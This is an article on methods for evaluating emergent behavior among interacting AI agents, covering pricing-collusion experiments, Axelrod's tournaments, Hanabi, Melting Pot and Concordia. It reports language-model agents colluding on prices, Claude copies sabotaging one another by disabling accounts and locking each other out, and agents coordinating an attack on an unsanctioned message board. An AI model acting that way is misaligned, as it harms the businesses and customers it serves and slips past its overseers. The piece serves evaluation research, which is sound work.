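# Measuring behavior that emerges among interacting AI agents: the obstacles and the partial solutions

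## What a test of interacting agents measures

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal in steps. A large language model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out with tools such as a browser or a payment service, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. Developers mostly test such agents one at a time. In use, however, agents increasingly interact with other agents, for example by selling in the same market, drawing on the same website or working on the same project. In the survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), a group from some thirty institutions, argued that testing each system in isolation does not match a future in which agents interact.

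Multi-agent evaluation mainly studies emergent behavior, a pattern in what a group of agents does that tests of each agent alone do not show. There is still little research on it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, counted only six papers on collective safety across the two fields, fewer than on any other theme in the review.

### The score as a function

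In a test of a single model, the evaluator sets fixed tasks and counts the successes, so the score depends on the model and the task. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest case, in which a score equals the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty. Where that equation holds, an evaluator who knows both numbers can predict how an agent will score on a task it hasn't been tested on.

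Real single-agent tests are messier than this because a score also reflects the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an analysis of 22 agent benchmarks, warns that a test can rank finished systems reliably but still rank the underlying models badly. Even so, the difficulty of the task in a single-agent test doesn't depend on which other agents are being tested.

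Once agents interact, the other agents become part of the task. The score is then a function with five arguments:

s(focal agent, counterparts, environment, time, chance)

The focal agent is the one under evaluation. Its counterparts are the other agents it meets in a run. A run is one complete interaction of one group in one environment. The environment is everything in the test except the agents: rules, payoffs, tools, communication channels and the wording of the task. Results can change over time because vendors replace their models and because agents with a shared history may act differently from strangers. Two runs with identical settings can also end differently because language models sample their words at random.

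Pricing experiments show how much an agent's counterparts alone can affect the outcome. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents set prices over many rounds in a simulated market. They compared the resulting prices with the competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. They prompted some agents to be "patient", seeking profit over a long horizon, and others to be short-sighted. The table gives the market price when a patient agent met one counterpart of each kind.

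| Counterpart of the patient agent | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Another patient agent | 22% |
| A patient agent on a smaller model | 21% |
| A short-sighted agent | 10% |
| A Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A Q-learning program with its learning frozen | 2% |

Q-learning is an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error from its own payoffs. An evaluator who tested only the conditions in the first row would have reported strong collusion, while one who tested only those in the last row would have reported almost none. Group size also mattered. With patient agents, prices were 36% above the competitive level in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five.

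### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviors as those that a system of interacting parts exhibits but none of its parts exhibits individually. They exclude mere accumulation. If ten agents each leak one customer record when tested alone, nobody needs a group test to predict ten leaked records.

In their survey, Hammond and colleagues discuss formal methods that describe a system once by its parts and once as a whole, then look for what appears only in the second description. They consider these methods computationally demanding and their practical value unproven. A simpler method is to test each agent alone, test the group, and look for behavior that appears only in the group. Few evaluations have done even this. According to *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large agent societies, existing evaluations examine scale, the quality of individual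 behavior or the realism of the simulation, but none directly measures whether interaction produces outcomes beyond what individuals achieve alone.

Under this definition, whether a behavior counts as emergent depends on how good the solo tests were. A richer solo test may reveal the behavior in a single agent, in which case it is an ordinary defect of that agent.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that solo tests, however thorough, cannot make group tests unnecessary. Their proof uses two simple kinds of agent. A sender with the number k sends the message k and stops. A receiver with the number k runs a dangerous program if it receives the message k, and otherwise stops. Alone, the sender never runs any program and the receiver never gets a message, so both are safe on every input. Together, a sender and a receiver are dangerous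 exactly when their numbers match.

A register of approved agents would not help either. Suppose a pair is safe exactly when both of its members are on the register. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four agents must be on it. Sender 1 and receiver 1 would then count as a safe pair, but they are dangerous together.

The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but it doesn't estimate how often real agents form one. An evaluator could expose a receiver by feeding it forged messages, though only if it found the right number. Franco and Gershenson allow that an evaluator can in principle check a whole group of agents with bounded memory as if it were one large agent, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the group. If each agent's memory can take N states, checking n agents may need up to N^n steps.

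Franco and Gershenson also see a likeness to their receiver in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent opened an unsanctioned message board, where about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also used the board to coordinate the attack. Franco and Gershenson infer that the behavior passed from agent to agent through the messages. That is plausible, but a firm conclusion would require running the same agents without the board.

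Practical guidance makes the same point without the mathematics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks those who deploy multi-agent systems to test for behavior that arises from interaction, even when each agent has already been judged safe on its own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) gave organizations a similar warning in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

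### One agent among others, or the whole population

An evaluator of interacting agents may want to know how one agent behaves among others or how the whole population behaves. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an expert workshop at the Brookings Institution, lists both as open research needs. People often treat these as one question, perhaps because the same runs can supply data for both, but the answers can support opposite conclusions.

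*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides the clearest example. Lee simulated a market of four sellers, each run by the cheapest version of Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The sellers set prices for 200 rounds and could not send messages. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times, and measured collusion on a scale where 0% is the profit of competing sellers and 100% is the profit they would earn by pricing as a single monopolist.

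With four copies of one model, Claude markets reached 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured nothing because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, where customers stop buying, and not because the sellers competed. Mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion. Markets that contained Gemini were more collusive than the single-model results would suggest, and markets that contained Claude were less collusive. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling on stable prices.

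These results describe whole markets, but the profits of individual sellers in the mixed markets show a different pattern. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest prices and pulled the market up, yet it earned the least of the three models that could sustain collusion. Its rivals priced a few cents below it, and it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Anyone who used profits to identify the model responsible for the collusion would have picked DeepSeek, whose own markets were far less collusive than Gemini's.

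Studying one agent and studying markets require different units of analysis. For one agent, the unit is the focal agent in a run. The evaluator keeps that agent fixed, draws its counterparts from a background population (the set of counterparts the evaluator supplies), and records what the focal agent does in each run. For markets, the unit is the market, and the evaluator records one result for each, such as its average price or whether the price settled. A market with four sellers therefore yields one observation. Counting four would overstate the evidence, because each seller's price responds to the other three.

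For some purposes, even a single group is too small a unit. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Du (2026) simulated users who copy whichever combination of model and attitude earns more, to find which mixtures a population drifts toward. No single run can answer that, because it depends on the make-up of the population over time.

### An invented case: four purchasing agents in a market

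In a hypothetical case, ten language models are sold as purchasing agents, which companies use to buy supplies. In each market, four agents bid for the same goods, each for a different company. An evaluator must state how often a purchasing agent ends up fixing prices with the others.

Buyers fix prices when they hold their bids below the level that competition between them would produce. No company has asked for this. Research on sellers calls the equivalent behavior autonomous algorithmic collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), following earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues, defines it as algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without any human design to collude.

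The market is mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. All four buyers gain if bids stay low, yet each could win more goods by bidding slightly above the rest. Lee's sellers were in a similar position, since they all gained if prices stayed high but each could earn more by undercutting the others. When all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each earned 0.20 per round. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs at 2.05 would earn 0.34, and each of the others would earn 0.08.

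Even with perfect data, the evaluator's question has more than one answer. Suppose that every market contains four different models, with all combinations equally common, and that price fixing occurs in half of the markets that include one particular model, X, and in no others. When it occurs, all four buyers take part. If X is in 40% of markets, 20% of all markets end in price fixing. X fixes prices in 50% of its markets. Any other model shares a third of its markets with X, so its rate is about 17%, although it would never fix prices without X. All three figures are correct, but the 20% measures the population, while the 50% and the 17% measure individual agents. If X appeared in more markets, the 20% and the 17% would both rise, and X's rate would stay at 50%.

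The evaluator faces five obstacles, all of which follow from the arguments of s:

- The result depends on the counterparts. A rate that the evaluator measures with three particular counterparts holds for those three, and rival companies may well choose others.
- There are too many possible groups. Ten models can fill four places in 715 ways if a model may appear more than once, and chance means that each of these needs repeated runs; Lee, with only four models, ran 11 of 35 possible compositions.
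- The population changes. Vendors update their models and companies switch vendors, so the mix of agents that the evaluator sampled may be gone by the time anyone relies on the result.
- Small changes in the environment can move the score. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, seemingly innocuous changes to the wording of a prompt altered the degree of collusion, although, as Keppo and colleagues point out, prices stayed above the competitive level throughout.
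- There is no stable baseline, meaning a result against which to compare the group's behavior. In Lee's market the competitive price is 1.33 with four sellers and about 1.47 with two, so the same price of 1.47 would count as elevated in one market and as ordinary competition in the other.

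## Choosing the agents that the tested agent meets

Researchers have studied the dependence of an agent's behavior and results on its counterparts longer than they have studied the other obstacles. It appeared around 1980 in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran to find out how best to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players separately choose to cooperate or to defect. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other earns nothing. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but two players who both defect earn less than two who both cooperate.

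### Axelrod's tournaments

Researchers submitted 14 programs to the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the highest average score won. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each over 200 rounds, and two that always defect earn 200 each. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-examined the full table of scores. Eight programs, including tit-for-tat, were "nice": they never defected first. Tit-for-tat earned between 595 and 600 points against each of these, but only 225 against Joss, a program that also copied the other player's last move but occasionally defected unprovoked. Tit-for-tat answered each defection with another,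 and the two punished each other for most of the game. An evaluator would therefore call tit-for-tat cooperative after seeing only its games with nice programs, but hostile after seeing only its game with Joss.

The nice programs scored about the same against each other, so their order depended on how they did against the rest. According to Rapoport and colleagues, two opponents, Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined that order. Tit-for-tat, which won the tournament, earned 597 points against each of them, while the other seven nice programs averaged 277 against Downing and 343 against Graaskamp. Without these two opponents, tit-for-tat's average falls from 504 to 490 and the other nice programs average between 504 and 515, so tit-for-tat would have come eighth.

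Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 63 programs. Tit-for-tat won again, which many readers took as proof that it was a good strategy in general. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. They then added every set of one to four newer strategies from a library of 209, and tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of these enlarged tournaments. When they added all 209, tit-for-tat finished outside the top 16.

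| Field | Result of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| First tournament, 15 programs | 1st |
| First tournament, leaving out games against Downing and Graaskamp | 8th |
| The eight nice programs alone | Tied for last |
| Second tournament, 63 programs, repeated 25,000 times | 1st in 63% of repetitions |
| Second tournament plus 209 newer strategies | Below 16th |

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a similar result from an earlier tournament with 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions. Both large tournaments drew their strategies from the same software library, though, so the two results are not independent.

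Knight and colleagues concluded that the second tournament had been "especially favorable" to tit-for-tat. Entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it. Programs in the second tournament cooperated on 75% of moves. In the field of 272 strategies, the best ones also cooperated with one another, but they appeared to exploit weaker strategies, which tit-for-tat never does.

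### Copies and strangers

Axelrod's programs at least had different authors, whereas developers of AI agents often use self-play, in which an agent meets copies of itself or the partners it trained with. Self-play takes few resources and doesn't require finding other agents. The alternative is cross-play, in which the agent meets agents made or trained separately.

The card game Hanabi is the best-known example of how far the two can differ. Players work as a team to play cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on a limited number of hints about color or rank. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) compared four training methods, each used to train twelve agents with different random seeds and network designs. All four methods built on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method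 for the game.

| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good in self-play, but the basic method nearly fails in cross-play, even though its agents all learned the same game in the same way. The agents had developed private conventions during training. One used a hint about the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", and another understood that hint as "play your second card".

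A simpler game shows the cause more clearly. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who train together settle on one of the nine and earn the full point. Strangers who each settled on one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

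Other-play trains agents to look for solutions of this kind by shuffling the names of interchangeable things, such as the colors in Hanabi, separately for each player during training. A convention that depends on a particular color then stops working, so the agent has to learn play that a new partner could follow.

Cross-play can mislead if the unfamiliar partners are too similar to the tested agent. The same researchers asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents, one trained by other-play and one by ordinary self-play. The self-play agent averaged 23.99 with itself, 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, and 9.15 with people. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people. The sample was small, but the design was careful. Both agents played with the same shuffled decks, and the order in which people played with them alternated.

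The number of copies of the same agent in a group also matters. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that three different agents were a harder test than two copies of one agent with a stranger. Agents trained with the paper's method, which discourages private conventions, had a much smaller gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Hanabi players all want the same thing. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, extended the idea of testing with strangers to competitive and mixed-motive games. Melting Pot is a set of small video-game worlds for two to sixteen players, such as an orchard where apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. It tests agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error from rewards. The protocol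 has four steps:

1. The developer receives the environment, without the counterparts that the test will use, and trains agents in it for as long as desired.
2. The evaluator separately trains a background population, rewarding each member for a chosen behavior. In a game about cleaning a shared river, for example, one counterpart cleans only if others are cleaning. The evaluator watches each candidate in 10 to 30 runs and rejects any that does not behave as intended.
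3. The evaluator fills some places in the environment with focal agents and the rest with members of the background population. Leibo and colleagues call this combination a scenario. The focal agents have never met these counterparts and cannot train further during the test.
4. The evaluator averages the rewards of the focal agents over many runs and leaves out the rewards of the counterparts.

With m focal agents, the score for a scenario is

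score = (1/m) × (expected reward of focal agent 1 + … + expected reward of focal agent m)

where the expectation covers both chance and the random draw of agents for each place. To make scenarios comparable, Leibo and colleagues rescaled the results so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. The worst was usually an agent that acted at random. The best was often an "exploiter", an agent that had trained directly on the test scenario.

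In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their collective behavior persists when a few unfamiliar agents join. In visitor mode, they are the minority, which tests whether they can recognize and follow an established group's habits. Leibo and colleagues also included a universalization mode, in which copies of one agent fill every place.

A maker of purchasing agents like those in the invented market could run a resident test with three copies of its agent and one rival, and a visitor test with one copy and three rivals. Which test matters more depends on how many companies buy the agent, which the maker may not know in advance. Leibo and colleagues make the same argument about self-driving cars. A manufacturer cannot tell whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the proportion may change from day to day.

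The protocol revealed weaknesses that self-play had hidden. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to be "prosocial" by sharing rewards among all players. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two types of prosocial agent did about as well in self-play as their selfish versions. Their scores fell closer to those of random play when they met unfamiliar agents. They had previously met only cooperators, so agents that defected could exploit them. In the game about the polluted river, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

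The universalization mode revealed a different problem. In a game about chemical reactions, one type of agent scored well in self-play and in the other scenarios but badly when copies of a single agent filled all the places. Some agents had learned specialized jobs and relied on others to do the rest, so a group of agents with the same specialty could not work.

Leibo and colleagues tested agents in 21 environments and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to over 50 environments and over 250 scenarios and allowed players to have different roles. In both versions, the focal agents have already trained in the same environment, with the same rules and map, so a drop in score during the test points to the unfamiliar counterparts as the cause.

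### The Concordia Contest

Melting Pot's agents move around a screen and cannot talk. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the protocol to language models for a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The contest used Concordia, software for simulations in ordinary language. Agents write the actions they attempt, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens and tells them the result.

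The contest had five environments:

- friends choose a pub to visit together
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play a series of small games, including the prisoner's dilemma

Smith and colleagues designed all five so that agents could do well by finding opportunities for mutual gain. As in Melting Pot, they used resident and visitor modes. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority.

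For two months, teams in the contest could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored in public scenarios. Smith and colleagues then tested the final agents of 25 teams in 14 unseen scenarios, with new settings and new counterparts. Most of the background populations were inclined to cooperate, but Smith and colleagues added some that were not, to see whether the submitted agents would adapt.

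Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the theoretical minimum of each scenario and 1 the maximum. The average was 0.43, but scores varied widely by scenario. Agents did poorly in most, passed 0.5 in several and came close to 0.9 in one. Before the contest, the researchers had labeled each scenario with the skills they expected it to need. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered a scenario's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

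Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the public scenarios than in the unseen ones. This suggests the teams had tuned their agents to the scenarios they could see. Because the settings and the counterparts changed together, it is hard to say which change caused the drop.

The final round shows the counterparts' effect more clearly. The five leading agents and the rational agent played each other, and Smith and colleagues ranked them by Elo, a rating from chess that rises with each win and rises more when the opponent is strong.

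| Agent | Rank and rating among all 26 agents, unseen scenarios | Rank and rating among six, cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1st (1588) | 6th (1433) |
| fluffyagent | 2nd (1577) | 2nd (1538) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3rd (1566) | 4th (1476) |
| taehun_cgcal | 4th (1564) | 1st (1561) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5th (1562) | 3rd (1533) |
| Rational agent | 16th (1477) | 5th (1459) |

The agent that had ranked first in the unseen scenarios finished last, behind the baseline, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. Ratings are comparable only within a column, because each rating depends on which other agents took part.

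Some of this reshuffling may be chance. In the unseen scenarios, first place was 24 Elo points ahead of fourth, which on the usual Elo scale means that the leader would win only about 53% of direct comparisons between the two. In the final, the agent that had been fourth was 128 points ahead of the former leader, which corresponds to winning about 68%. When Smith and colleagues ranked the final with three voting methods instead of Elo, the top three stayed the same, but the former leader came fourth and the rational agent came last. The winner's lead is therefore more reliable than the former leader's last place.

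All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams could change only the software around it. This was fair to teams with small budgets, but it meant the contest compared ways of directing one small model that is now far behind the leading ones. The contest did not test how models from different developers behave together.

### Scripts, copies, other models and people

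An evaluator can fill the background population with scripts, trained agents, copies of the tested model, other developers' models, or people. Trained agents like those in Melting Pot react to what the tested agent does, but each can act only in the environment where it was trained. An evaluator can use a language model in a new environment by changing its prompt, but has less control over what it will do there.

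Scripted agents give researchers the most control. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), a Claude model had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, so its reports would eventually contradict the honest ones. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 0.85.

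Because the scouts followed a script, only the rate of lying changed along the curve, and Anthropic could calculate how well a listener would do if it ignored the liar as soon as contradictions exposed it. Neither would have been possible with a live model as the liar. But a scripted liar cannot adapt by telling the truth until it is trusted, then lying when it matters most, or by arguing when another scout contradicts it. The experiment measures how well a model notices contradictions, and a model that does this well might still be fooled by a liar that plans ahead.

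Copies of the tested model do adapt, and they are the easiest counterparts to obtain. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran each model 120 times, for four hours at a time, and sorted the runs by how they ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
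- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed on a resolution
- without a settlement

With every model, agents took the others for saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return, for example by disabling their accounts or running scripts that kept killing their programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had locked the others out and later let them back in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

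The 98% describes groups of three Mythos 5 agents, not the model alone. All three agents must agree to a truce, whereas one agent can be enough to cause a lockout. If one Sonnet 4.6 agent joined two Mythos 5 agents, it might lock them out before they could negotiate, which would make truces rare. The Mythos 5 agents might also talk it into a truce or lock it out first. The results for groups of copies of a single model are consistent with all of these outcomes, and averaging the two models' rates would not show which to expect.

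An evaluator also cannot work out from the truce rate how willing a single agent is to make peace, because copies of the same model do not decide independently. If they did, a truce rate of 98% would mean that each of the three agents was willing about 99.3% of the time (0.993³ ≈ 0.98). In a different experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents on the same model gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. This similarity can make a group look better or worse than a mixed one would. Claude agents in a simulated market matched each other's prices to the penny without any private messages, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma they all defected at the same moment and ruined their own scores. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and "presumably, won't all be Claudes".

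A few studies from 2026 have put different models on the same team, and their results differ. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. When a Grok 3 Mini agent played with o4-mini teammates, the team scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. The score did not collapse as it had with earlier Hanabi agents. A plausible reason is that language models learn from much of the same human writing and so share conventions from the start, whereas the earlier agents invented theirs. Ramesh and colleagues call the mixed-team result preliminary, and both models are now old.

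Evaluators can't always estimate a mixed group's results without running it, because the results may not fall between those of groups made up of copies of one agent. In Lee's pricing experiment, two GPT sellers were enough to unsettle any market of four. The results may differ from those in Hanabi because the incentives differ. Hanabi players share one score, so a stronger player has reason to make up for a weaker one. Sellers in a market can gain at each other's expense, and a single unpredictable seller can upset an arrangement that the others would have kept.

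People are the most expensive counterparts, but the Hanabi experiment suggests that agents are a poor substitute for them. The self-play agent scored only 3 points lower with similar agents than with copies of itself, but almost 12 points lower still with people. For an agent that will negotiate with human buyers, even a small test with people may be more useful than a large one with other agents.

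### Does the choice of counterparts decide the result?

All this supports the objection that the evaluator decides the result by choosing the counterparts. For example, the patient agent in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues could look collusive or almost competitive depending on the other seller. A company that wanted its purchasing agent to look safe could test it only among counterparts that never go along with price fixing.

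The usual recommendation is to use varied counterparts and hold them out, meaning hide them from the developer until the test. A developer who doesn't know the counterparts cannot tune an agent to them, and the drop that the Concordia teams reported suggests that such tuning is common. But the evaluator still chooses the counterparts, so holding them out does not correct for the evaluator's own bias.

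Variety helps more with the evaluator's bias, because it reduces the weight of any single counterpart. A larger set of counterparts is not necessarily more varied. Ten language models that behave similarly may be a narrower test than three scripts that behave differently. Axelrod's second tournament had four times as many programs as the first, yet its field suited tit-for-tat because so many entrants had the same winner in mind. An evaluator can check for variety by measuring how the counterparts behave, for example how often each cooperates and how it responds to a defection.

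Evaluators can also let other people supply the agents that the tested agent meets, as Axelrod did with his open invitation and Smith and colleagues did in the final round of their contest. No single person then chooses all the agents, although the people who submit them may still think alike.

None of this removes the evaluator's influence, but publishing the result for each counterpart along with the average lets readers see how large that influence is. They can then leave out one counterpart at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. Leaving out two opponents was enough to overturn tit-for-tat's first victory. For the second, Knight and colleagues tried almost 79 million larger sets of opponents and found that adding a few opponents seldom changed the winner, but adding a few hundred did. I would trust neither victory as a general ranking, but the second is clearly more robust.

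Testing an agent against a small part of a large field may also be nearly as informative as testing it against the whole field. Axelrod found that programs' scores against just five of the others explained 98% of the variation in overall scores in the second tournament. Knight and colleagues got 96% in their reproduction. After running the whole field once, an evaluator could test a new agent of a similar kind against only those five. However, the five represent only the field they came from, and the relationship may not hold for agents that behave differently.

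These checks take Knight and colleagues little work because the prisoner's dilemma has only two players. Once every pair has played, an evaluator can calculate the result of any larger tournament by adding up the existing scores. In a market with four buyers, replacing one can change how the other three treat each other, so the evaluator has to run each new group from scratch.

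## Choosing which groups of agents to run

A complete test needs separate runs for every possible group of agents, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of models.

### Counting the groups

In the invented market, ten models compete for four places, and one model may fill several places. To count the groups, imagine the ten models in a line with nine bars between them, and put a cross beside a model for each place it fills. Every group is then one arrangement of nine bars and four crosses. Choosing which 4 of the 13 positions hold crosses fixes the arrangement, so the number of groups is

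C(13, 4) = (13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 715

For n models and k places, the formula is C(n + k − 1, k).

An evaluator who wants to know about only one model, the focal agent, can give it one place and vary the other three, which leaves C(12, 3) = 220 groups. If the places differ, for example because one company has a larger budget, it matters which model buys for which company. Filling all four places from the ten models then gives n^k = 10^4 = 10,000 possible assignments.

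Companies also usually turn one model into several different agents by giving it different prompts and tools. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, changing the prompt was enough to make an agent patient or short-sighted. Three configurations of each of ten models would give the evaluator 30 agents to combine.

| | Ten models | Ten models, three configurations each |
|---|---|---|
| All groups of four | 715 | 40,920 |
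| Groups that contain the focal agent | 220 | 4,960 |
| Assignments to four distinct roles | 10,000 | 810,000 |

The number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. Ten models, each in a single configuration, can form 24,310 different groups of eight if a model can appear more than once. An evaluator can reduce the number of groups to test by using a small reference pool, which is a fixed, stored set of counterparts, but the results then cover only interactions with that pool.

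### The runs that each group needs

Because agents act partly by chance, one run per group is rarely enough. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that a group fixes prices in less than 1% of its runs. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent runs all end without price fixing is (1 − p)^N. The evaluator needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

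The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. For a rate of 1%, it gives 300 runs, and the exact answer is 299. Each run counts once, no matter how many agents take part in it.

Testing the 220 groups at 300 runs each takes 66,000 runs, none of which can include price fixing. Testing the 4,960 groups takes about 1.5 million. The 95% confidence applies to each group separately, so if all 220 groups fixed prices in exactly 1% of runs, about 11 would still show no price fixing in 300 runs.

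An evaluator who wants only the average rate needs far fewer runs. If 300 runs in randomly drawn groups all end without price fixing, the average rate across groups is below 1% with 95% confidence. But a low average doesn't rule out a dangerous group. If one of the 220 groups fixed prices every time, 300 random draws would still have about a one in four chance of missing it.

Cost already limits which groups researchers test. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested seven language models on 180 tasks in which each agent knows only part of what the team needs, such as the ingredients in stock or the guests' tastes. Every team consisted of copies of one model. They write that computational and financial constraints kept them from testing partner composition extensively. They ran 7 of 28 possible pairs in the two-agent tasks and 7 of 196 possible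 teams in the tasks for a leader and two workers, where testing every team would have taken 28 times as many runs. They also justify self-play on the ground that the tasks are purely cooperative, but in Hanabi, which is also purely cooperative, agents that scored almost full marks with copies of themselves failed with unfamiliar partners.

Evaluators can avoid running every group in several ways, and one hypothetical behavior is a good test of them all. Suppose the focal agent, X, fixes prices only when models Y and Z are both in its market. Of the 220 groups that include X, 10 contain both Y and Z. An evaluator who picked 20 of the 220 at random would have a 38% chance of missing all 10.

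### Deciding after each run what to run next

In adaptive sampling, the evaluator uses the results so far to choose the next group, and stops paying for groups whose results are already clear. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, developed a method of this kind called ResponseGraphUCB. It serves a ranking system, α-Rank, that depends only on whether an agent would earn more or less if another agent took its place. The procedure has four steps:

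1. List every pair of groups that differ in one agent.
2. Run a group from the list, then update its average payoff and the confidence interval around that average.
3. Cross a pair off the list once the intervals of its two groups no longer overlap.
4. Stop when the list is empty, and calculate the ranking.

When Rowland and colleagues ran every group equally often, they needed on the order of 1,000 runs per group to rank agents reasonably well in a soccer game and a poker game. In randomly generated games, a version of ResponseGraphUCB with looser confidence intervals needed roughly a tenth as many runs as the stricter versions, but it gave up the mathematical guarantee that the ranking is correct. Using symmetry also cut the number of runs from 244 to 20 in a small game where the two players' positions are interchangeable and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each result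 also gives the result with the positions swapped.

The soccer game also showed how the method can fail. Ten agents produce 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions reached their limit of 100,000 runs. One sampling rule finishes each comparison before starting another. When the evaluator required high confidence, this rule used most of the runs on a handful of matchups and left many of the other comparisons wrong. Close contests cause this, because halving the gap between two payoffs roughly quadruples the runs needed to tell them apart, and an exact tie may never be settled. The purchasing market would have 9,900 comparisons, even if the four places were interchangeable.

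Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, object that many of these comparisons hardly affect the final ranking. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of every payoff and its uncertainty. Before each run, it simulates possible results for every matchup and picks the matchup expected to reduce uncertainty about the ranking most. In a game with only four strategies for each player, choosing one matchup took 80,000 ranking calculations. This is worthwhile only if a run takes much more computation than a ranking calculation, which is often true of long runs with language models. Yan, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings*, save runs by concentrating matches on the strongest players. This suits a tournament, but a safety evaluator may care just as much about a weak agent.

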